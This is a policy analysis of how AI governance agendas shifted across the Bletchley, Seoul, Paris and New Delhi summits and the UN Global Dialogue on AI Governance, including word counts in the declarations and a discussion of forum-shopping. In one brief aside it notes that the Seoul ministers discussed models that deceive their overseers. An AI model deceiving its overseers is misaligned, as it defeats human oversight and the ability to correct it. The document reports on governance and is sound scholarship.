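France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. The preparations were divided among five working groups rather than confined to one narrow scope. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports that they involved more than 700 people and that 800 companies and civil-society organisations were consulted. Singh and Verdier, who co-chaired the group on AI governance, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations for seven months. The Bletchley summit had been limited to around 100 participants.

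Organisers can consult widely and still keep firm control over the subject. Contributors worked within tracks the French organisers had introduced, such as innovation and culture or the future of work, much as governments answering the UN's consultation picked from a list the General Assembly had drawn up. The organisers also described the change as a way to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality", which puts a delegate worried about loss of control in an awkward position before the discussion begins.

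The text was effectively finished before the first speech in Paris. EU governments voted on it by written procedure, and the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that voting opened on 5 February and closed on the evening of 6 February, with every delegation in favour of endorsement. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that on 7 February the Council's secretariat sent delegations the wording "to be adopted" on 10 and 11 February, flagging only a minor change to the title. A leader who disliked the wording could still decline to sign in Paris, but it was too late to change it.

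Governments listed six priorities in the statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories. They wanted wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and better-coordinated governance. They also announced an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. In one short paragraph on safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which is more or less the misinformation that Britain had kept off the agenda in 2023. The statement does not mention misuse by terrorists or loss of control.

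It also does not mention the thresholds for severe risks that ministers in Seoul had wanted ready for the summit in France. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues had warned that a host-led system could neglect ongoing work if the next host was not interested in it. Ministers at one summit can assign a task to the next, but the new host does not have to put it on the programme.

Every host left military uses of AI off the agenda. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note that limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Other exclusions varied by host. Britain left out bias, for example, while France left out loss of control.

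The Brussels Times's *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), President Trump's science adviser recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had gone to Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". This suggests that Washington thought the text still had too much of the old safety agenda in it. The British government, by contrast, objected partly to what had been dropped. It said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security.

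People who work on AI safety disliked the change for reasons closer to the British government's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called Paris a missed opportunity, the same phrase civil-society groups had used for Bletchley. Velasco and colleagues had already doubted whether all the subjects on the French programme needed coordination at this level. They feared that a wider scope would shift attention from the few developers of advanced AI to a much larger set of technology companies, and draw the summits into arguments over matters like social media regulation.

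### New Delhi

The fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). India organised the summit around seven pillars, which it called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The declaration has a section for each, so the host's division of the work became the outline of the text, and safety was confined to one of the seven pillars.

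The text of that pillar, "Secure and Trusted AI", echoes a sentence from the first declaration but drops its mention of risks and urgency. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration.

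India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News reports give smaller numbers because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined.

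The United States is on the official list, along with the United Kingdom, China and Russia. But Kratsios, speaking for the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the progression in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the change was much more than cosmetic. He also complained that too many forums kept up a "general atmosphere of fear". The only one he named was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

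The New Delhi declaration gave the United States little to reject. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. In Paris, governments had reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN Dialogue and had listed gender equality and human rights among the matters that governance should cover. The New Delhi declaration omits all three. It also contains neither "climate" nor "equity", which Kratsios attacked as obsessions in his speech.

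This looks like the usual trade-off in drafting a text that governments are free to refuse, where softer wording keeps more signatures. The finished text doesn't show whether India left those subjects out to win over the United States or because it did not want to include them. American officials also stood to gain from India's theme of wider access, because they wanted to export American AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) states that aim in its title, and Kratsios used his speech to announce new finance for countries importing American AI systems.

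Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand had signed in Paris, and Nigeria had also joined at Bletchley and Seoul, but none of them is on the list of New Delhi endorsements. The African Union Commission is also missing. They could have refused, or their paperwork could just have been slow, as it evidently was for three other countries that joined after the summit closed.

### Counting words

The table shows how often selected words appear in the body of each of the four texts, excluding titles and lists of signatories. The Seoul text is the leaders' declaration.

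| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Bias or discrimination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Environment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The fall in uses of "safety" is so regular that it is easy to read too much into it. The Bletchley text is the longest of the four, which inflates its counts a little. The Seoul counts depend heavily on which document is used. The ministers' statement uses "frontier" 13 times and describes catastrophic risks in detail, but calls them "severe". A reader who searched only for "catastrophic" would conclude that the subject had vanished within six months, when ministers were discussing biological weapons and models that deceive their overseers.

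New Delhi's zeros are misleading for a different reason, which is that the declaration covers some subjects without using the counted words. "Capacity" never occurs, although much of the text is about skills, affordable access and shared research infrastructure, which are all forms of capacity-building. "Environment" doesn't occur either, but one section covers energy-efficient AI and AI's demands on natural resources. Counts also give a word in a list the same weight as a word in a promise, so Bletchley's one mention of bias counts as much as a mention in a plan to address it. The counts are most useful where they agree with a reading of the whole text, as they do for the disappearance of frontier AI from the last two declarations.

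### Lost focus or overdue correction?

Supporters and critics of these changes agree that they happened. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, described the New Delhi summit as a move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world. People who think the hazards are real would say the same move neglected the original purpose of the summits.

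On that second view, the summits did work that nobody else was doing. Velasco and colleagues argue that many bodies discuss AI ethics, standards and development, but no other forum is devoted to the most capable systems. At Bletchley, the United States and China endorsed the same text about the dangers of such systems. In 2026 both countries again endorsed a common text, but it contained nothing about those dangers.

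The opposing view is that the world never chose Bletchley's focus, and so did not lose it when the agenda changed. One rich government chose it and invited 27 other countries, three of them African. On this view, as more countries joined, the agenda moved towards what they had wanted all along. The UN's later consultation, in which governments put capacity-building first, supports the claim about what they wanted. Kratsios, whose position is very different, endorsed part of this view when he said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy".

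The guest list only partly explains why the summits' subjects changed. Seoul had nearly the same countries as Bletchley but a noticeably broader programme, so a new co-host was enough to start the shift. The shift was also not simply a victory of poor countries over rich ones, since the United States, the richest AI power, said it wanted to stop talking about safety.

The content of the new agenda is also a reason to doubt that it was a correction. The organisations that protested in 2023 wanted more attention to discrimination and to the people AI was already harming. The New Delhi Declaration has sections on skills and social empowerment but does not mention bias, discrimination or human rights. Even the Bletchley Declaration had called for attention to bias and human rights, though those organisations thought that summit too narrow. Countries that wanted access to AI can reasonably argue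 that the summits came to reflect their priorities, but campaigners against present harms lost ground between Bletchley and New Delhi, as did the people worried about catastrophe.

The Seoul summit is a problem for those who regret the lost focus on the gravest risks and blame the broader agenda. Seoul's agenda was broader than Bletchley's, but its ministers' statement was stronger on those risks than the Bletchley declaration, so breadth by itself did not drive them out. Afterwards, hosts with other priorities took over and the United States stopped wanting the subject discussed. Some of the safety work also continued outside the declarations, in the government institutes that test AI models and in the International AI Safety Report.

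### What should the summits be about?

Velasco and colleagues set out three possible scopes for the series, each with a summit as its precedent:

- **Advanced AI only.** This is close to Bletchley's approach. It permits concentrated work on the most serious risks, but governments may find it too negative and too blind to what the technology could do for them.
- **Advanced AI and its opportunities.** Seoul is the model. The summits would also discuss uses such as scientific discovery, and who gets access to them, which should attract more countries without losing sight of the most capable systems.
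- **Advanced AI and other AI topics.** This was France's choice. It lets in more people and subjects, at the price of uncertainty about who needs to be there and which problems require a summit at all.

The paper recommends splitting the series into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, and countries would qualify by criteria such as their AI capabilities or legal authority over leading developers. The provisional list of participants has fifteen countries and the EU. It includes the United States, China and India but no African or Latin American state. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would consider how AI can serve the public interest.

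The plan would change both the agenda and who controls it. A committee of Track 1 members would write a multi-year programme and choose Track 1's subjects, while the host would keep control of Track 2. Three successive hosts would plan together, an idea the paper takes from the EU, where groups of three presidencies agree a shared 18-month programme. Each host would still make the final decision on what its own summit produced. This system would have made it harder to drop the thresholds that ministers proposed in Seoul.

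The paper concedes that a separate track may divide the subject artificially, and that a small group will look less legitimate than a large one. It argues that small groups reach agreements more easily, and that poorer countries already have places in global institutions that deal with broader questions about AI. Britain made the same argument in 2023, and it has the same weakness. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1, so a country such as Kenya could discuss AI's benefits but would have no part in negotiating the text on advanced AI, which might affect it just as much. Two of the paper's 30 authors also have an interest in the plan, since they work at Google DeepMind and it would give leading AI companies a place in Track 1. Not every author necessarily supports every recommendation.

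India did not adopt the idea. The New Delhi summit was organized around the host's seven pillars and had a single declaration for everyone. Switzerland has said it will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It has joined a text at all four summits so far, but it is not on the provisional list for Track 1. The paper would allow only Track 1 members to bid to host, so Switzerland could not have applied under those rules.

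## Who sets the agenda for AI at the United Nations?

A summit host can change the summit's subject within a few months, as France and India did. At the United Nations, governments wrote the subjects into a General Assembly resolution before they knew who would chair the first meeting. The two diplomats who later chaired it could not remove any subjects, but they could decide how to group them, what to call each group and which to take first.

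### Writing the mandate

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology, as part of the Pact for the Future. They agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and left the details for later. Delegates in New York began negotiating those details in January 2025, and the UN published their drafts.

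The second revision of the draft resolution is the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the changes in the third, and the United Nations' fourth revision is dated 17 July. The final text is General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

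| | Second revision | Third revision, 24 June 2025 | Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | Resolution, 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | Six | Adds open-source software, open data and open AI models | Seven | Seven |
| Military uses | Describes the Compact as non-military | Says the resolution does not touch military AI | Extends the limit to the work of the panel and the Dialogue | Same as July |
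| Result due by the 2027 review of the Compact | A chapter on AI governance | A separate resolution | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |

Every theme from the second revision was still on the list in August. Drafters who want every delegation's support tend to add themes without removing any, because it is usually easier to include one delegation's favourite subject than to persuade another to give up its own. Delegates also expanded a theme that had originally read only "capacity gaps". By July it covered access to AI applications and high-performance computing for developing countries.

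The other themes are safe, secure and trustworthy AI; AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications; the interoperability of governance approaches, meaning whether different countries' rules can work together; human rights; and transparency, accountability and human oversight. Governments agreed to this broad list of seven themes without ranking them, which left the choice among them to the co-chairs, whose job under the resolution is to "identify the main topics".

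According to the sentence that introduces the list, governments set up the Dialogue to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to help close digital divides. All seven themes, including safety, come under that purpose. A delegate worried about losing control of advanced models can raise that concern under the safety theme, but the resolution does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risks.

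The commitment for 2027 grew stronger and then weaker. In July delegates were considering "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", which companies and campaign groups could also have endorsed. By August consultations had replaced the negotiations, common understandings had replaced the declaration, and companies and campaign groups were no longer offered the chance to endorse the result. Presumably some governments did not want to negotiate a text.

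### The military exclusion

The Dialogue cannot take up military uses of AI, because the resolution's preamble confines both new bodies to civil matters. The draft of 24 June was the first to apply any such limit to the resolution itself.

It is not clear who asked for this. The drafts do not show which delegations proposed changes, and Digital Watch reported the addition without naming a sponsor. States that are building military AI have an obvious motive, but others could also have asked for it. The Compact already dealt only with civil matters, so a cautious delegation might only have wanted to stay within its scope. Others may have preferred to discuss weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

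That committee had already taken up the subject. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 on the First Committee's recommendation. Before then, groups of states had discussed the subject outside the UN. So this case of gatekeeping kept military AI out of one UN forum while another was beginning to deal with it. As a result, governments discuss the same technology in two places, and the companies and campaign groups admitted to the Dialogue cannot use it to question governments about military AI.

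### Adoption without a vote

The UN General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, and no government forced one. The same morning, the Assembly did vote on a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, approving it by 114 votes to 1 with 19 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the United States had asked for that vote and cast the only vote against.

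Consensus in the Assembly is therefore weaker than a strict consensus rule, because a lone objector can record its objection but cannot block a text that most members want. Drafters still have a reason to accommodate a powerful state, since it can ignore whatever they create. The United States, for example, stayed out of the Dialogue, or at least on its edges.

The EU and the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries, both welcomed the text and signalled what they would press for later. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and warned others not to take this as a retreat on capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the participation of groups other than governments.

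### Seven themes in four clusters

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in September 2025, and consultations began the following January. Its first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country.

The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* proposed sorting the seven themes into four clusters. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the clusters "do not reopen or renegotiate" the agreed areas, which suggests some governments were watching for that. The wording of the titles also suggests this. The draft described the first cluster as covering "societal, cultural and economic dimensions", but the final title restored all six adjectives from the resolution, including "ethical".

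Even so, the co-chairs made choices that the resolution had left open. The resolution mentions AI's "implications", but they called the first cluster "AI opportunities and implications". They placed opportunities and capacity-building before safety and human rights. They also combined safety with interoperability, so delegates had one session to discuss both what AI systems might do and how national rules fit together. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from the UN's intellectual property agency introduced that session mainly as a discussion of interoperability.

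The draft timetable also favoured large delegations. The draft note scheduled the sessions on opportunities and on capacity-building at the same time on the first afternoon, and those on safety and on human rights at the same time on the second morning. A country that sent one AI specialist would have had to choose between them, although the UN says it designed the programme with smaller delegations in mind.

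The co-chairs also renamed the governments' main session, the plenary at which ministers spoke. In the draft it was about "advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches". The final programme, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, omits the word "governance" and calls it "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches". It is hard to say how much difference this made, since ministers generally arrive with their speeches written.

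UN officials had their own priorities. All five speakers at the opening ceremony came from the UN. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He also announced a pledge on child safety and called for a global fund for AI and more openness about AI's environmental effects, although the environment is not one of the seven themes.

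### What the consultation measured

The UN received 1,532 written submissions by 30 April 2026. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. It gives no percentages, so the margins may have been wide or narrow.

Respondents ticked up to four themes without ordering them, so a group's ranking presumably reflects how many of its members ticked each one. This method can hide strong preferences. Suppose nine of ten governments think capacity-building matters most and tick it, while all ten tick safety, which those nine consider less important. Safety then ranks first by ten ticks to nine.

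The respondents also chose themselves. There are 193 member states, so a good response from governments could represent governments as a whole. There is no complete list of the world's civil-society organisations, and the replies came from those that had heard of the consultation and had time to write. ITU described the wish for the process to continue beyond July as an area of consensus, based on more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total. The other respondents may have agreed or been indifferent.

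Comparing the groups' answers is more useful than looking at any single ranking, since every group answered the same question. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. The difference between groups therefore seems at least as likely to reflect a split between governments and everyone else, including organisations in their own countries, as a split between rich countries that worry about safety and poor ones that want access. The UN could test this by publishing the results for each type of respondent within each region.

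A vote for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was not necessarily a vote about catastrophic risks, either. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026), a scholar of AI ethics, asked for human accountability and control, and for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". Someone with her views could still choose the safety option. Someone who fears a catastrophe could choose it too but had no other obvious option, whereas a respondent worried about discrimination could also choose human rights, social implications or transparency.

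Putting safety first is also compatible with supporting capacity-building. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Dialogue to find ways of financing it in the Global South. In a submission to the United Nations, the Global Digital Justice Forum, another civil-society coalition, wanted governments to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle under which all countries share a duty but some owe more than others. Most governments would word this more diplomatically, but a minister seeking cheaper access to computing power could accept it.

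Some respondents tried to reframe the themes instead. The Brussels think tank CFG proposed tying all seven to a single test of how autonomously an AI system operates relative to its users and whether anyone governs that autonomy. The co-chairs kept the resolution's wording of the themes. Governments had already agreed on that wording, so a written submission had little chance of changing it.

### What governments said in Geneva

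More than 1,000 organisations attended alongside the government delegations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compares the statements. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Nor did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes cooperation on capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

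The scholars conclude that governments disagree about whether the world needs an approach to AI based on human rights. That is plausible, but statements that omit human rights are weaker evidence for it than statements that mention them. Well over a hundred governments share the Group of 77's statement, and wording that some of them dislike is easy to leave out. Uruguay, a member of the Group, raised human rights when it spoke for itself. Japan did not mention human rights either, so the disagreement is hard to describe as one between rich and poor countries. All of these governments had accepted the mention of human rights in the resolution a year earlier, and none was asking the Dialogue to drop the theme.

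The speeches show which subjects governments chose when they had a few minutes and could talk about anything. The only recurring theme that the scholars thought might produce commitments was universal access to AI and the ability to set conditions on that access. That theme suits the UN, which has a long-standing mandate for development.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions complained that delegates at the sessions discussed human rights more in some clusters than in others, and that outsiders had few chances to engage governments directly. They wanted delegates to treat non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a safety failure and to consider prohibiting or suspending some uses of AI. These uses included both present harms, such as mass biometric surveillance, and catastrophic risks, such as systems that help people build chemical,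 biological or nuclear weapons.

Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, found that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, but surveillance falls under human rights and human oversight. Perhaps governments that surveil their own citizens did not want to raise the subject, and other governments did not want to accuse them. The omission of surveillance is closer to a nondecision than the omission of warfare, since no rule kept surveillance out.

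### The summary

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Its four areas of "emerging convergence" correspond fairly closely to the clusters, with one exception.

| Themes in the resolution | Cluster in Geneva | Nearest area of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and other implications | AI opportunities and implications | AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks |
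| Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models | Bridging AI divides | Persistent divides and the need for investment |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; interoperability | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Cooperation and interoperable approaches |
| Human rights; transparency, accountability and oversight | Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights, and especially the protection of children |

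The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the four areas, either in the FAQ or in the fuller version from UN ODET. The areas include only the interoperability half of the safety cluster. The theme that most non-government groups had put first did not get an area of its own.

The co-chairs may not have intended to bury the subject. They were reporting points of agreement, and they also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". If governments agree on the need for investment but disagree about what safety requires, an accurate list of agreements will omit safety. But the next round starts from this summary, so a subject too contested to be listed in 2026 will be at a disadvantage in 2027.

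### An equal seat or the lowest common denominator?

ITU says the Dialogue gives every government "an equal seat" and that developing countries attend with full standing to shape outcomes. The record supports much of this. Few African countries took part in the early summits, whereas developing countries helped draft the mandate at the UN. What the Group of 77 called its core priority grew from two words to a long clause. El Salvador helped choose the topics of a world meeting on AI, an opportunity no summit host had offered it.

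A more sceptical view is that an equal seat is worth little in a forum that makes no decisions. The UN says that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that it cannot counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, or impose binding constraints on either. Many other countries would still depend on technology that they neither develop nor fully control, even with a speaking slot in the plenary.

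Aneja and Gupta question even the agenda that developing countries won. They argue that describing limited access to AI as a gap to fill assumes that more access is good, and leaves aside who profits when AI spreads and whether it works in development projects at all. Governments that want computing power could fairly reply that nobody asks rich countries to settle these questions before they buy chips. But a forum that assumes more access is good will find it hard to discuss cases where a country would do better to refuse a system.

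Supporters of the UN are among those who worry that a universal forum will settle for the lowest common denominator. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), by a researcher at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, says that the universality that makes the forum legitimate also makes it hard for countries to move beyond what all of them already accept. The drafts of the resolution support this, since delegates replaced the promised declaration with common understandings as they looked for a text that everyone could accept.

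The co-chairs, however, did not need any government's consent to the summary. But they had to keep governments willing to return, and a summary that embarrassed several of them might have done the process more harm than good. Expecting such a response, which Friedrich called "anticipated reactions", can restrain a chair as effectively as a veto. Universal membership is one cause of vague texts but clearly not the only one, since the declaration from the New Delhi summit, where the host chose the guests, contained no firmer commitments.

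To get around this problem, Chatham House suggests that smaller coalitions work on particular subjects and use the Dialogue to connect them. Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible reports of AI incidents. These modest goals could mean that a small developer has to prove only once that its product meets the rules. They would also let the most willing governments set standards that others adopt later, which would return some power over the agenda to small groups.

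### What the next co-chairs can change

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea, to chair the session in New York on 3–4 May 2027. They cannot extend the session beyond two days or let it cover military AI.

The co-chairs have more freedom over the subjects than the consultation form implied. The resolution introduces the seven themes with the words "including with regard to", so the list is not closed, and the co-chairs again identify the main topics. They could separate safety from interoperability, put human rights first, or stop scheduling the human rights session at the same time as the one on safety and interoperability. They could also give a session to the environmental impact of AI, which the civil-society coalitions want them to name as a priority.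 These are procedural choices that no government has to approve, although a government that disliked one could complain loudly.

The resolution also requires the co-chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) places in September 2027. This task is harder than the one in 2026, when the co-chairs could write what they thought they had heard, because governments now have to agree, which gives each of them some power to keep a priority out.

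The co-chairs must also consider the 2026 summary, which gives more weight to access, investment and child protection than to subjects it treats as unsettled. A government that wants frontier AI among the priority areas would therefore do best to raise it before the first draft. Campaigners against surveillance face the same deadline but have less access to the people writing the draft.

At the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue continues. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could give the Dialogue less priority but could not abolish it alone, because the Assembly created it. The resolution provides for yearly meetings and sets no end date, so it seems the Dialogue will continue unless the Assembly acts to end it.

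## How do the United States, China and smaller clubs choose where AI is discussed?

The Dialogue in Geneva, which opened on 6 July 2026, competed with two other meetings. On 25 and 26 June the United States gathered governments in Washington to talk about chips, minerals and investment. On 17 July China opened a conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a new AI organisation. A government that dislikes the UN's seven themes can avoid arguing about them by persuading enough others to meet elsewhere and talk about something else.

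### Shopping, shifting and building

Forum-shopping is a legal term for choosing the court most likely to rule in one's favor. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, Busch (2007) studied governments that can take a trade complaint either to a regional body or to the World Trade Organization (WTO). He argued that they consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as the case at hand. A regional ruling sets a precedent for a few trading partners, while a WTO ruling sets one for nearly all of them. A government that wins a broad precedent can later use it against other countries, but they can also use it against that government. So some governments prefer a narrow precedent, some a broad one, and some none at all.

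AI governance has few binding rules and no court of this kind, so the parallel is loose. But governments do quote agreed wording to each other, so the same worry could apply. In a club of seven allies, a country with leading AI companies might accept a strict sentence about testing models that it would refuse in the General Assembly, where 192 other governments could cite it.

*Regime-shifting* is more ambitious than forum-shopping, which seeks a favourable decision under existing rules. A regime-shifter moves rule-making to another body in order to change the rules. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity Symposium* (Alter, Meunier and colleagues, 2007) takes the distinction from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer. In his example, a group of developing countries lost ground on patents in trade talks, turned to bodies such as the World Health Organization for friendlier statements,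 and then used these to seek exceptions at the WTO.

A government can also build a new forum, which is often easier than reforming an old one, according to *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018). New forums appeal to rising powers because older institutions still favour the states that were strong when those institutions were founded. China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which the United States tried to undermine. The bank pledged $1.7 billion in loans in 2016, its first year.

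### Who gains from having many forums?

*The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007) argues that having many overlapping institutions favours powerful states, which are partly responsible for the overlap. Narrow forums make it harder for weak states to form coalitions across subjects. A country with valuable minerals might want to trade access to them for computing power and a say in safety rules, but it cannot strike that bargain if three separate bodies handle the three subjects. Fragmented institutions are also hard to reunite. And because the fragmentation looks accidental, powerful states don't have to answer for its gaps.

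Powerful states can also "abandon—or threaten to abandon" a forum that does not meet their demands, as Benvenisti and Downs put it in a passage that Alter and Raustiala quote. The threat may be enough, as in the earlier example of three members bargaining over strictness, where the member with an alternative forum brought the proposal down from 60 to 40 without leaving.

Other scholars think overlap between forums can help weaker states. A government that cannot get a subject onto one agenda can try another. It may also find allies among the staff of international organisations, who can use the overlap to get around obstruction by states. Alter and Raustiala accept that working in many forums takes money, lawyers and delegates, which favours rich countries, but conclude that the effect of overlap varies by issue. Its effect on AI therefore depends on how governments have used the forums available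 to them.

### Washington's change of mind

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration complained that too many efforts at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague "codes of conduct", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for surveillance. But it chose to argue harder inside those bodies, and told the State and Commerce departments to use America's position there to promote approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. For export controls, it wanted agreements among smaller groups rather than "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

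Two months later, at the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios outright rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". This was a sharp break from the earlier American positions listed in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2020, and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The first two came during Trump's first term, so which party holds the presidency doesn't fully explain the change.

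Washington still sent a White House adviser to speak at the Dialogue in Geneva, and it remained concerned about dangerous models. In the Action Plan, the administration told federal agencies to test whether frontier systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 allowing developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release.

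The United States therefore has a better fallback than most countries if governments agree on nothing. It can deal directly with the companies that build the most advanced systems, many of which are American, while a country without such companies depends on tests it did not design and whose results it may never see. By the reasoning about take-it-or-leave-it offers, a government with that fallback will accept fewer of an international forum's proposals.

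### Pax Silica

The United States did want a forum on the supply chains behind AI, and in December 2025 the State Department launched one, Pax Silica, with Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Israel. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) covers semiconductors, minerals, energy, data centres and frontier models. Governments also agreed that it was important to confront "non-market practices", including overcapacity and dumping. They did not name China, but these are standard Western complaints about Chinese industry.

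Ten new partners joined at the second summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, the EU, Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, bringing the total to 24. A wider group of 35 signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It supports "pro-innovation regulation", joint research on energy and minerals, private investment and wider access to computing power. It does not contain the word "risk" or mention human rights, discrimination or the environment, and the closest it comes to safety is the word "secure".

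A trade initiative can leave risks to other forums, but the signatories went beyond trade when they endorsed a general approach to regulating AI. A government that later proposes strict rules on AI developers may hear that it has already promised a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Busch found the same concern about precedent in trade disputes, although the initiative's text is not binding.

Pax Silica also complicates the claim that narrow forums weaken poorer states. Minerals and access to computing power are on the same agenda there, so Chile, a large producer of lithium and copper, may have more to bargain with in Washington than in a UN session on capacity gaps. Panama can offer its ports, and American officials plan to start a pilot project there to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. In this forum, though, these countries cannot easily link their minerals to demands about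 surveillance or model safety.

It is not clear how much members of Pax Silica will get from it. Tanner and colleagues report a discussion, without naming the speakers, in which several participants asked what the initiative had to offer without a public roadmap. They also said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

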